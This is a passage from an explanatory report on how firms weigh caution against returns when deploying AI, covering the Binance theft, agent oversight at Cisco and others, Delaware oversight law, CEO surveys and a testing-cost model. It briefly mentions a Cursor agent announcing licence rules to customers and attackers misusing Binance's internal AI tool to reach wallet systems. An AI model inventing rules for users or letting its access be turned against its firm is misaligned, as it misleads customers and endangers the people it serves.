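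It is harder to judge whether an approval rule would have prevented the shopping site's AI-related incident. If the inaccurate information came from an AI tool, a rule about AI-written code would not have helped, because the engineer made the change. Requiring approval for every "AI-assisted" change might have helped, but only if the engineer had thought to mention that a chatbot supplied one of the facts. Amazon could avoid relying on engineers to disclose AI use by basing approval on what a change might break, which would also catch mistakes they make without AI.

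Checking only the riskiest changes would also take much less time. If 1,000 engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to check one, checking them all takes 1,250 hours a week, the full working time of about 31 people. If only 5% of the changes could stop customers from paying or delete live data, checking just those takes about 63 hours a week, the working time of fewer than two people. Checking every change would be a real burden at Amazon, which cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and early 2026. Tessl notes that engineers were among the groups hit hardest.

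Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tools and were tracking progress. Under a goal like that, managers get credit for adoption but not for tightening permissions first. This incentive is similar to the launch bonus that skews a sponsor's judgement. No public figures show how much time the tools saved Amazon, so outsiders can't tell whether a slower rollout would have served it better.

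### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea made unauthorised withdrawals from Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, traced the theft to an engineer's laptop, from which the thieves had apparently reached a service that could submit withdrawals. Binance found no sign that anyone had stolen the private keys to its wallets. It suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover all losses.

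A fuller report on 3 November described an intrusion that had lasted months. The attackers used a tampered developer tool and a fake job interview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. An engineer downloaded malware disguised as a technical test for the job. The attackers then moved from one developer's device to another until they reached the service that authorises wallet transactions. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of the engineers who worked on wallets.

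Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the withdrawals in the attack lasted nearly four hours. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. Binance had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by the end of October. But 채 (2026) reports in *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출* that customers still withdrew $5.2 billion more than they deposited in the 46 hours after withdrawals resumed.

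### How much the AI tool contributed

Most of the steps in the theft needed no AI. Thieves have long used fake recruiters and tampered software, and moved from weakly protected computers to better protected ones. The new element was an AI tool Binance had given its staff, which could do some of that work for an intruder.

Binance says the attackers first got in through people and software downloads. The most dramatic headlines go beyond what the company has published. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames staff who let AI write their code. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) points out that the company's report does not establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft by itself.

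Without the AI tool, the attackers might have taken longer or failed. They might also have succeeded, since they had months and already controlled some engineers' devices. Binance's findings are preliminary, and the company has a reputation to protect. It has hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*), and their work may better show whether the attackers needed the tool.

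Binance knew its staff could be a weak point. In July 2026 its security chief, Jimmy Su, said that the company sent employees fake phishing messages every month and could fire those who repeatedly failed, according to Cointelegraph's *Binance ‘red teams’ its own staff every month to keep hackers out* (2026). Such tests make mistakes rarer, but a company with many engineers has to expect that one of them will eventually make a mistake.

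### What would have limited the theft from Binance

Binance seems to have lacked a strong enough barrier between ordinary developers' devices and the service that authorises withdrawals. An AI tool that works on both sides of such a barrier weakens it, because someone who takes over the tool on one side may be able to use it on the other. Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

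An ordinary pre-launch review could easily have missed this. Many firms treat internal tools as low-risk, as JPMorganChase typically does, and give them a shorter check. A reviewer would ask what data the tool sends to its vendor and whether its answers are accurate, but might not ask the more important question of what an intruder on an employee's laptop could make it do. Binance has not said who approved the tool, what the reviewers asked, or whether anyone objected, so it is unclear whether anyone in a control function warned about it and was overruled.

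Keeping the AI tool away from the wallet engineers' systems would have slowed the engineers down. If 50 engineers each lost two hours a week, at $150 an hour, the restriction would cost $780,000 a year. A theft could have taken the $3.5 billion that remained out of reach, so the restriction would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about one in 4,500. Even a sponsor who thinks the CISO is far too pessimistic should accept that cost. The same restriction on the customer service department would be much harder to justify.

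A limit on withdrawal speed might have reduced the loss more than any rule about AI. The thieves took about $1.6 billion an hour on average. Worried customers later withdrew a net $113 million an hour, about a fourteenth as much. A system that paused withdrawals above, say, $500 million an hour might have let those customers keep withdrawing but stopped the thieves within about 20 minutes. Thieves who knew the limit could have stayed below it, but they would have needed almost 13 hours to take the same sum, giving Binance more time to notice.

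The comparison is rough because the net figure subtracts customers' deposits, so their total withdrawals were higher. The limit would also have to run on a separate system, or the thieves could have switched it off. The thieves may have bypassed such a limit at Binance. A limit set too low will sometimes delay honest customers, and traders care a great deal about getting their money quickly.

### How Cisco, Intuit, Workday and ServiceNow oversee agents

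By September 2026 some large technology companies were adding controls on AI agents already in use. Kell (2026) describes several of them in the Fortune article *AI agents are going rogue*. In August, Cisco, which makes networking equipment, launched MyAgent, a platform that brings together the language models, agents and company data staff are allowed to use. About 90,000 employees have access, and Cisco says half were using it daily within two weeks. Thimaya Subaiya, its head of operations, refuses to authorise agents from outside vendors. Employees may build their own, but a central team must approve them. It had approved about 700.

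If most of those approvals came after the August launch, the team was clearing more than 100 agents a week. That is much faster than the months many firms report for a single AI project, though Kell doesn't say how many agents the team refused or how closely it checked them. Cisco's approach also puts a lot of access in one place. This makes agents easier to monitor, but an intruder who took over the platform could reach far more than one who took over a single tool. Building a tool in-house doesn't make it safe, since Binance's AI tool was also internal.

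Intuit, which sells financial software, tracks every request to its AI system and records every response. Its chief technology officer, Alex Balazs, told Kell that the company included security, risk and fraud controls in its first sketch of the system because they are hard to add later. He also thinks firms expect too much if they rely on the model to behave well. Records like Intuit's would help settle disputes like Amazon's over whether AI caused an outage, but they can't prevent an outage unless a person or another program is watching in time to step in.

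Workday manages the identities of its AI agents with a register called an "agent system of record", which it also sells to customers. This comes closest to addressing the problem at AWS, because a firm can give an agent with its own identity fewer rights than the engineer it works for. Gabe Monroy, Workday's chief technology officer, also wants engineers to understand each agent's risks and wants the teams that run agents to take responsibility for security. Kell lists ServiceNow, a workflow software company, with the other three companies that are adding layers of oversight to monitor, govern and contain agents.

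These companies' plans largely match official advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to give agents separate identities and limited permissions, monitor them, and keep the ability to intervene, according to a summary by the security company Darktrace. But Kell relies on executives describing their own projects, and several of their companies sell this kind of product. None of them gave Kell incident counts from before and after the controls were introduced, so it is too early to say how well the controls work or how much they slow people down.

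### How AI-assisted attacks change the case for caution

Three NCSC officials wrote in the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using software designed to test a client's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the officials as stressing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

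This gives a CISO a better reason to object to a badly secured AI tool. A firm that launched an assistant with excessive permissions in 2024 might have had time to fix the mistake before anyone else found it, but by late 2026 a firm had much less time. The NCSC also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so a CISO can usually set specific conditions, such as removing old credentials and narrowing permissions, instead of refusing.

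The same speed makes it risky to deny AI to the firm's own security team. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a particular weakness. If staff take 30 days to find and repair it by hand, the attacker has about a 3% chance of finding it first. If AI cuts that time to three days, the chance falls to 0.3%, so refusing the tool adds less than three percentage points of risk. But if attackers use AI too and their daily chance rises to 1%, the chance that they find the weakness first is 26% with the slow repair and 3% with the fast one, so refusing the tool adds 23 points.

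The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Before the theft, Binance had claimed that its AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses from scams and phishing (The Block, 2026, *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses*). The figure is Binance's own estimate of losses that never happened, so it deserves some scepticism. But even a tenth of it would be a large benefit, and a general ban on AI at Binance would have removed that benefit as well as the tool the thieves used.

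KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC went further and urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. A firm whose approval process takes a week can't update that quickly. But Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions recent outages in the US that seem to come partly from the rush to fix weaknesses that AI had found. An AI agent that installs updates across a whole company also needs the kind of broad access that caused the damage at AWS.

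Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief and one of the three officials behind the November statement, wrote about this problem in September. An attacker can fail and try again, but a defender's mistake may shut down the business. He therefore advised starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For more ambitious uses, the NCSC suggests judging how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether staff can reverse the action. By those tests, a firm could let AI search its code for weaknesses straight away but still require a person to approve firewall changes.

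According to Martin, Chismon also noticed that some board members would see a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's computers as much like a successful attack, except that they would have someone to call and blame. A CISO who expects that blame has a personal reason to leave defensive AI switched off, even when that makes a successful attack more likely.

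## How boards and chief executives weigh caution against returns

When a business sponsor and a control function cannot agree on an AI project, the chief executive usually decides, and the board may question the decision later. At the many large companies incorporated in Delaware, choosing the cautious option gives directors little extra legal protection, because they already have wide freedom to take business risks, provided they make an honest effort to learn about serious problems and respond to them.

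### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. Shareholders who think directors have harmed the company can sue on its behalf (a derivative suit). But Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even for gross negligence, and nearly all large companies do. Shareholders who want damages for poor supervision therefore usually have to prove bad faith.

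Lawyers call such cases *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 decision about improper payments at a healthcare company. Shareholders can win by proving either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings, known as red flags. In 2006 the state's highest court confirmed that directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty.

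The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, one of the largest US ice cream makers. After a listeria outbreak in 2015, the company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, even though the law required the company to keep its food safe and its survival depended on doing so. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable.

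The closest precedent for AI security is a suit that SolarWinds shareholders brought against the company's directors, separately from the SEC's case. Between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the hack in December 2020, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 from three managers, including Timothy Brown, whom the SEC later sued. The committee planned to return to risk management the following January, possibly including cybersecurity, but never did. Meanwhile, the company had been using the password "solarwinds123". Its shares fell almost 40% after it disclosed the hack.

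In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the suit. He thought the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, and he called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers. But the shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke the law. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two working committees, and there was no sign that anyone had told the directors about the password. "Carelessness absent scienter is not bad faith", he wrote, where "scienter" means knowing that one's conduct is wrong. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

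Glasscock also distinguished breaking the law from taking a business risk. How much a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business decision for the board, unless a law sets a minimum. He noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case. Judges are reluctant to go further because almost any decision to accept a risk looks foolish after a loss.

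If a board reads a CISO's objections to an AI agent, accepts a 2% chance of losing $100 million, and the loss occurs, the directors would very probably owe nothing. They would be at much greater legal risk if they ignored reports that a hiring tool was breaking discrimination law, however much money it saved. They could also face a claim if the company's legal compliance depended on an AI system and they had never arranged to receive reports on it.

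The board therefore needs a reporting system but does not have to refuse risky projects. A board can meet this low standard while supervising badly. The SolarWinds directors won their case, but the company's shareholders lost more than a third of their investment. A general counsel who tells the board that it is legally protected has not shown that the project is a good idea.

### Officers' duty to pass on warnings

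Executives have a similar duty of oversight. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of allowing a culture of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. He argued that Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against officers, according to Duane Morris (2023).

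Vice Chancellor Laster disagreed, holding that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas of responsibility, and must address red flags there or report them to their superiors. Officers also can't ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because it falls outside their area. Like directors, they are liable only if they act in bad faith.

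The suit soon failed. On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because the shareholders had not stated a valid case, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains. He then dismissed the claims against Fairhurst because the board could decide for itself whether the company should sue him. Shareholders will therefore find it hard to enforce an officer's duty unless most of the board is also compromised.

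Under this ruling, a chief risk officer (CRO) who learns that an AI agent is showing employees files they are not allowed to open should fix the problem or tell someone who can. A CRO who has given an honest and complete warning has probably met this duty, even if the chief executive decides to continue. The ruling therefore gives control functions a reason to warn clearly, but little reason to insist on a refusal. How it applies to CISOs who are not formally officers is less clear.

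A chief executive may overrule a warning that a project might lose money, because that is one consideration among several, but a warning that the project breaks the law requires an investigation. Control functions can help by stating which kind of warning they are giving, since "legal has concerns" could mean either.

### What surveys show about the pressure for returns

Between September and November 2025, PwC (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories what AI had done for their companies in the previous year. Thirty percent reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs, including 12% who reported both. The remaining 56% had seen neither benefit, and 22% of all respondents said AI had raised their costs. The chief executives' most common top concern was whether their company was changing fast enough to keep up with technology.

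Many of the companies behind the 56% figure had hardly used AI, so it doesn't show that AI failed at most of them. Even in the most common area, finding and winning customers, only 22% of chief executives said their company applied AI extensively. The survey is also a weak guide to large firms, since only 28% of respondents led companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. PwC concludes that isolated projects often fail to produce measurable value, whereas deployment across the whole company does. That may be true, but PwC sells advice on AI and would benefit if companies acted on this conclusion.

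PwC's data offer some support to both sides of the argument about caution. Companies it classed as cautious grew two percentage points more slowly than others and had profit margins three points lower. But PwC defined cautious companies as those that had been deterred from large investments by geopolitical uncertainty and planned no major acquisitions, which has little to do with reviewing AI. Struggling companies also have good reasons to be careful. In favour of caution, listed companies with the fewest concerns about trust, including AI safety and privacy, returned nine points more to shareholders over a year than those with the most, though companies that are doing well may simply attract fewer complaints.

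Chief executives also worry about their own jobs. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) describes a February 2026 Harris Poll of 900 chief executives at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed to deliver, and 87% said they would stake their job on its success. Dataiku sells a platform for building and governing AI, so it benefits when executives have both high hopes for AI and fears about it.

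The announcement gives one figure as 78% in the headline and 80% in the text, and it puts the share of chief executives whose boards are pressing for results at both 62% and 67%. Dataiku reports that the job-risk figure rose from 74% a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier survey, the *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), covered about 500 chief executives in four countries, while the new poll covered eight countries.

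Some of Dataiku's other results suggest chief executives are warier than the headline implies. About half (51%) had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation. More worried about overinvesting while the market had no clear leader (65%) than about underinvesting (35%). Chief information officers gave similar answers in Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026). Of 600 surveyed, 74% thought their role would be at risk without measurable gains from AI, and 85% said difficulty in tracing or explaining AI's output had delayed or stopped projects.

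Boston Consulting Group (BCG) got a lower figure for job risk than Dataiku. In BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), half of 640 chief executives said their job stability depended on getting AI right, and 72% said they were their company's main decision-maker on AI. Getting profit from AI ranked only ninth among the worries that keep chief executives awake. Their fear of dismissal seems real but probably weaker than Dataiku's headline suggests. Only 6% of the 2,360 executives in BCG's full survey said their organisation would reduce its investment in AI if it did not pay off within a year. This could be patience with a new technology, or it could mean that few firms have decided what would make them stop.

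Boards may be adding to the pressure to deploy AI quickly. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a March survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors, most of them at private companies. About 60% of the chief executives said their board was rushing AI, and more than half wanted directors to understand the gap between hype and reality. Chief executives thought 35% of their performance evaluation depended on returns from AI, while directors put it at 27%. Directors who were less sure of their AI knowledge were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly, which BCG suggests reflects a fear of missing out.

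BCG sells advice to both boards and chief executives, and a disagreement between them is a reason to hire it. The respondents also didn't necessarily come from the same companies, so the survey does not show a chief executive and a board disagreeing about the same project. BCG's press release also gives two different figures for the share of chief executives who think boards overestimate AI's abilities, a third in the text and 63% in a chart caption.

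Even so, the results complicate the usual picture of an eager chief executive and a cautious CISO. A chief executive may face directors who want faster results and a CISO who wants more time. One who expects to be fired for showing no return may approve a weak project just to have something to report. A chief executive can better resist pressure from both sides by showing them what the firm would lose and gain from a delay.

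### When another month of testing stops paying

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent for customer service would earn a firm $1.4 million a month until a newer system replaces it on a fixed date. Testing costs $100,000 a month, so each month of testing before launch costs the firm $1.5 million, including lost earnings. A serious incident would cost $50 million. Without testing, the chance of such an incident during the agent's life is 16%, and each month of testing halves that chance because engineers fix the faults that testers find.

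| Months of testing | Chance of an incident | Expected loss from an incident | Cost of waiting and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| 1 | 8% | $4 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 2 | 4% | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| 3 | 2% | $1 million | $4.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 4 | 1% | $0.5 million | $6 million | $6.5 million |

Testing is worth another month as long as

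(chance of an incident now − chance after another month) × cost of an incident > cost of another month.

The first month of delay cuts the expected loss by $4 million and the second by $2 million, so each is worth more than the $1.5 million it costs. A third would cut it by only $1 million, so the firm should launch after two months and accept a 4% chance of an incident. A sponsor who launches immediately makes the firm $3 million worse off on average, and a CISO who holds out for a 1% chance makes it $1.5 million worse off.

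The estimates don't have to be exact. Two months remains the best choice if an incident would cost anywhere from $37.5 million to $75 million, so the sponsor and the CISO can disagree about that cost by a factor of two and still agree on a launch date. What happens during the month matters more. If the request sits in a queue, the firm loses $1.4 million and the agent is no safer. A chief executive who hears that a review needs four more weeks should ask what the reviewers expect to learn in that time and what result would change their minds.

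Other assumptions can change the answer considerably. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

| Change | Best length of testing |
|---|---|
| None | Two months |
| Each month of testing cuts the chance of an incident by a quarter instead of half | One month (a second would break even) |
| The agent would run for three years whenever it started, so waiting postpones the gains but doesn't reduce them | Three months (a fourth would roughly break even) |
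| Staff can undo most of the damage, so an incident costs $5 million | None |
| The agent could also cause a ruinous loss, and the board limits the chance of that to 1 in 10,000 | Five months |

A firm that learns less from testing should do less of it. If another month of testing will hardly reduce the risk, the firm delays the gains for little benefit. It would do better to redesign the agent, limit what it can do, or refuse it if the remaining risk outweighs the gains.

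When a delay only postpones the gains, the cost of waiting is mainly the interest on the money. Three years of gains come to about $50 million, so at 10% a year, receiving them a month later costs about $400,000. Sponsors often present the full month's gains of $1.4 million as lost, which is right only if the end date is fixed or customers will have moved to a rival by the time the agent launches.

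### A small chance of ruin

The last row adds a hypothetical 1 in 500 chance that the agent causes a $2 billion loss, which would bankrupt the firm. Each month of testing halves this chance as well. Before any testing, this risk adds $4 million to the expected loss. If the firm considers only averages, a third month of testing would now break even, so the possibility of bankruptcy barely changes the launch date.

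A firm can't rely on averages here, because a bankrupt firm can't collect the gains from later projects. If it launched 20 such agents a year for ten years without testing, it would have about a one in three chance of bankruptcy, even though every launch looked profitable on average. A board can set a limit on the chance of a ruinous loss as part of its risk appetite. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the firm has to test for five months instead of two. Leaving aside the ruinous loss itself, the extra three months cost the firm about $2.75 million on average, which the board can treat as an insurance premium.

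Such a limit can also be abused. It is possible to imagine almost any system causing a disaster, and testers can rarely measure a chance as small as 1 in 10,000. A CISO who cites the risk of ruin should therefore describe how it would happen. A clear description may also suggest a cheaper solution than testing. If the disaster requires the agent to pay out $2 billion, engineers can cap its payments at a much lower figure. The withdrawal limit that might have slowed the thieves at Binance works the same way.

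### Launches that a firm can reverse

If staff could undo most of the damage, the firm in the example should launch immediately, because the first month of testing would save only $400,000, far less than it would cost. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has long argued that companies should make reversible decisions quickly and deliberate slowly only on those they can't undo.

But reversing a launch does not always reverse its harm. A firm can switch off an agent in minutes and reclaim some mistaken refunds, but it cannot recall customer files that the agent has sent to a stranger. If half of all incidents were irreversible, the average incident would cost $27.5 million, and one month of testing would be worthwhile again. Staff also have to notice the problem in time, so a firm without good monitoring should not count on reversing anything.

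Firms can make many launches more reversible by starting with a small group. If an AI agent serves only 5% of customers at first, most incidents will affect fewer people, and the firm can learn from real use while earning some revenue. A small launch helps less with security flaws, because an attacker may need only one compromised agent to reach every customer's file.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. JPMorganChase needed little evidence to justify blocking ChatGPT because it could easily lift the block. A refusal that causes a firm to miss a contract or lose its best engineers is much harder to undo, so it deserves closer examination.

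### The Yale framework for placing agents

A chief executive can't do these calculations for every agent. In *Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein*, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026) at Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute propose a quicker way to sort them. They draw on company documents and dozens of conversations with senior technology leaders to argue that where a firm uses an agent matters more than which vendor's agent it buys.

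They first ask how close the agent is to the customer. In direct use, the customer deals with the agent, with no employee between them. In mediated use, the agent helps an employee who deals with the customer, for example by suggesting replies during a call. In background use, the agent does work such as restocking a warehouse, and the customer notices only the result. They then ask how easily the firm could reverse a mistake, and combine the answers into four groups.

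| Group | Type of use | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound the advantage | Customers are unlikely to be upset, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Restocking, route planning, staff scheduling | Move quickly |
| Build the guardrails | Closer to customers, but the firm can manage mistakes | Drafts that a professional checks before sending | Deploy with human review and a clear way to escalate problems |
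| Close the gaps | Background or mediated work that firms automated too fast, so that errors are building up | Bulk claims processing, credit-risk work | Tighten controls and add human review where the risk is highest |
| Wait for maturity | Close to customers, and mistakes are hard to reverse | Medical triage or lending decisions without a human | Wait, and run pilots in safer areas |

Sonnenfeld and colleagues' main example of background use is the logistics company C.H. Robinson. Its 30 AI agents handle more than 318,000 shipment tracking updates a month, and the company moves about a third more freight than in 2019 with about a third fewer employees. Sonnenfeld and colleagues point out that an error rate of 0.5% would still affect about 1,600 shipments a month. For mediated use, they cite the accounting firm EY, where 150 agents extract data and prepare drafts for 80,000 tax professionals,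 who check everything before a client sees it.

Much of the supporting evidence is weak. The success stories come largely from companies describing their own projects, and C.H. Robinson could have become more efficient for other reasons. Sonnenfeld and colleagues also point to complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, which rose from about 770,000 before ChatGPT's release to more than 1.5 million afterwards, mostly at firms with high exposure to AI. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at those firms, and AI has made it easier for customers to write complaints.

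The framework is still useful because it turns a general argument about AI risk into questions that a sponsor and a CISO can answer about one use case. It would have discouraged Cursor from letting an agent announce licence rules to customers. It also gives firms a sensible order for deployment, starting with work where they can catch mistakes before customers notice.

However, distance from the customer is a poor measure of security risk. Customers never dealt with Binance's AI tool or Amazon's coding agent, but both played some part in serious damage. Asking the question about reversibility might have caught the problem at Binance, because cryptocurrency thefts are hard to reverse. But Sonnenfeld and colleagues end with the simpler advice to "deploy quickly, where the agent is invisible", and a firm that followed only that rule could give its least visible agents the most dangerous access.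 Adding a third question, about what an intruder could do with the agent, would correct this.

### What firms tell investors about AI risk

Listed US companies must describe their most significant risks in a yearly report called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for terms related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and it has probably risen further since. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

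In the AI-related sentences from 50 companies' reports, including those of the ten largest technology firms, legal risks came up most often, with an average of 11 sentences per report. Competitive risks, which included failing to adopt AI fast enough, followed with eight. Companies therefore warn investors about both using AI that causes harm and being too slow to use it.

These warnings are weak evidence of how carefully a company reviews its AI. Companies have a legal reason to list every plausible risk, because investors may sue over one they omit, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a lot of vague, standard wording. A few companies were more specific. The IT services company Cognizant was unusually frank that caution costs money, saying that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias could be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". The sample of 50 is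 too small to show how common such frankness is.

Directors can still use the report to check their own supervision. If a company tells investors that inaccurate AI output could harm its business, the board should be able to say who monitors that accuracy and when it last heard from them. A board that can't has a gap in its oversight, although a general statement of risk probably wouldn't count as a red flag in court. Glasscock took that view of general industry warnings about cyberattacks in the SolarWinds case.

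### Evidence from banks with strong risk functions

Boards also have to decide how much power to give the people who warn them. The best evidence comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and active.

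They then compared each company's score with its risk and profits in the following year, using data from 1995 to 2010. Companies with higher scores had lower tail risk (less exposure to extreme losses) and a higher return on assets. Those with strong risk functions before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better.

Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies, according to an earlier version of their study (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010). For the years 2000 to 2008, the link between strong risk functions and lower risk remained after they accounted for size, profitability, corporate governance, how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, and any fixed differences between companies. The result therefore did not simply reflect some banks always having been more careful than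 others.

The finding on profits is the most relevant to a chief executive who sees control functions as a cost. If strong risk functions mainly blocked good business, these companies should have earned less, but they earned more. However, strong risk functions were not randomly assigned, and a bank's leaders may have become more careful at about the same time as they promoted the CRO. Their own caution could then explain part of the result.

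The study may also be a poor guide to AI for two other reasons. Banks in that period mostly faced loan and market losses, for which they had decades of data, while a CRO who reviews an AI agent has little past experience to draw on. Caution is also more valuable in a crisis, and the period included the worst one since the 1930s. A strong risk function might look less valuable in a period when the main danger was falling behind competitors.

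The index also measures the risk function's standing, not how often it refused something or how long its reviews took. A CRO with high standing might use it to stop projects, or might be confident enough to approve them with a few conditions, as JPMorganChase's CRO did with its internal language models. The study therefore supports giving the CRO independence and direct access to the board, but not a slow review process, which a firm can have even when its CRO is weak.

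## Proposals for letting risk teams shape AI projects early

A strong risk function can work quickly, and consultants and security executives have proposed many ways to speed up AI reviews without weakening them. Most of their evidence is anecdotal. Researchers have measured similar arrangements in mortgage lending, software and drug approval, and their results support sorting requests by risk and keeping a reviewer whose goals differ from the sponsor's. They also found that staff manipulate fast approval paths and that hurried reviewers make worse decisions.

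### Bain's proposal

Bain wants reviewers involved early because they tend to turn defensive when sponsors ask them only for a final yes or no. By then the sponsor has spent most of the budget and may have promised a launch date. Suppose an AI assistant needs a search tool that checks file permissions. If a reviewer points this out in the second week, the engineers switch to a tool that does. If the reviewer points it out in the 20th week, they may have to rebuild the assistant, and the sponsor will see the advice as obstruction.

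Bain recommends four changes. An AI council should rank use cases and weigh their value against their risk. Each project team should get a risk partner while it is designing and building prototypes, to help the sponsor through the approval process. The firm should also publish its minimum requirements, train product managers to recognise the main warning signs, and offer a fast path to projects that show none of them. Finally, the controls should depend on whether the AI assists a person, acts with a person checking, or acts alone. AI that acts alone needs stricter controls because nobody approves each step.

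| Change | Delay it addresses | How it can fail | How it might weaken independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI council | Departments wait for one another, and nobody ranks the requests | It meets once a month and becomes another queue | Members who backed a project may be reluctant to criticise it later |
| Risk partner | Reviewers find problems after the team has done the expensive work | The firm has too few partners | The partner comes to share the team's hopes for a launch |
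| Minimum requirements and a fast path | Sponsors send incomplete requests, and simple ones wait behind hard ones | The requirements go out of date | Sponsors partly judge their own projects |
| Controls matched to autonomy | Reviewers treat a drafting tool like an agent that pays refunds | Someone changes a setting, and an assistant becomes an agent without a new review | Sponsors may press for a lower level than the system deserves |

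Bain offers thin evidence for involving risk teams early. Bain says one bank had fewer handoffs and faster delivery after adding risk specialists to its product teams. It says an online bank sharply reduced non-compliant messages to customers and last-minute escalations after introducing short training courses and one-page guides. Bain names neither bank and gives no figures, so outsiders can't check how large the gains were or whether something else caused them. Elk (2025) made the case to Forbes readers in *Four Ways To Turn Control Functions Into AI Accelerators*. Elk leads Bain's AI Solutions practice in the Americas, which benefits when firms reorganise their reviews.

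Other consultants' figures are no better. EY estimates that cybersecurity accounts for $36 million of the value of each company-wide initiative it is involved in. But firms probably involve their security teams most in their largest initiatives, which would be worth more anyway.

The most obvious obstacle to Bain's plan is staffing, since Bain concedes that most legal, risk and compliance departments don't have enough people to join every project team. If one risk partner can follow six projects at a time, a firm with 300 projects needs 50 partners to cover them all, but only 13 to cover the riskiest 75. A firm therefore has to sort its projects by risk before it can assign partners sensibly.

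*Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools* (Geller, 2026) reports an EY survey which found that businesses take AI governance seriously but that their plans lag behind the technology they use. Autonomy is only part of the risk, as Binance's AI tool showed.

### Evidence on approval boards

Many firms already have a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to IT systems before they take effect. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how these boards worked at financial firms in 2019. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, and the FCA suggested that they might be coordinating changes more than checking them. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected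 a single change, although major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

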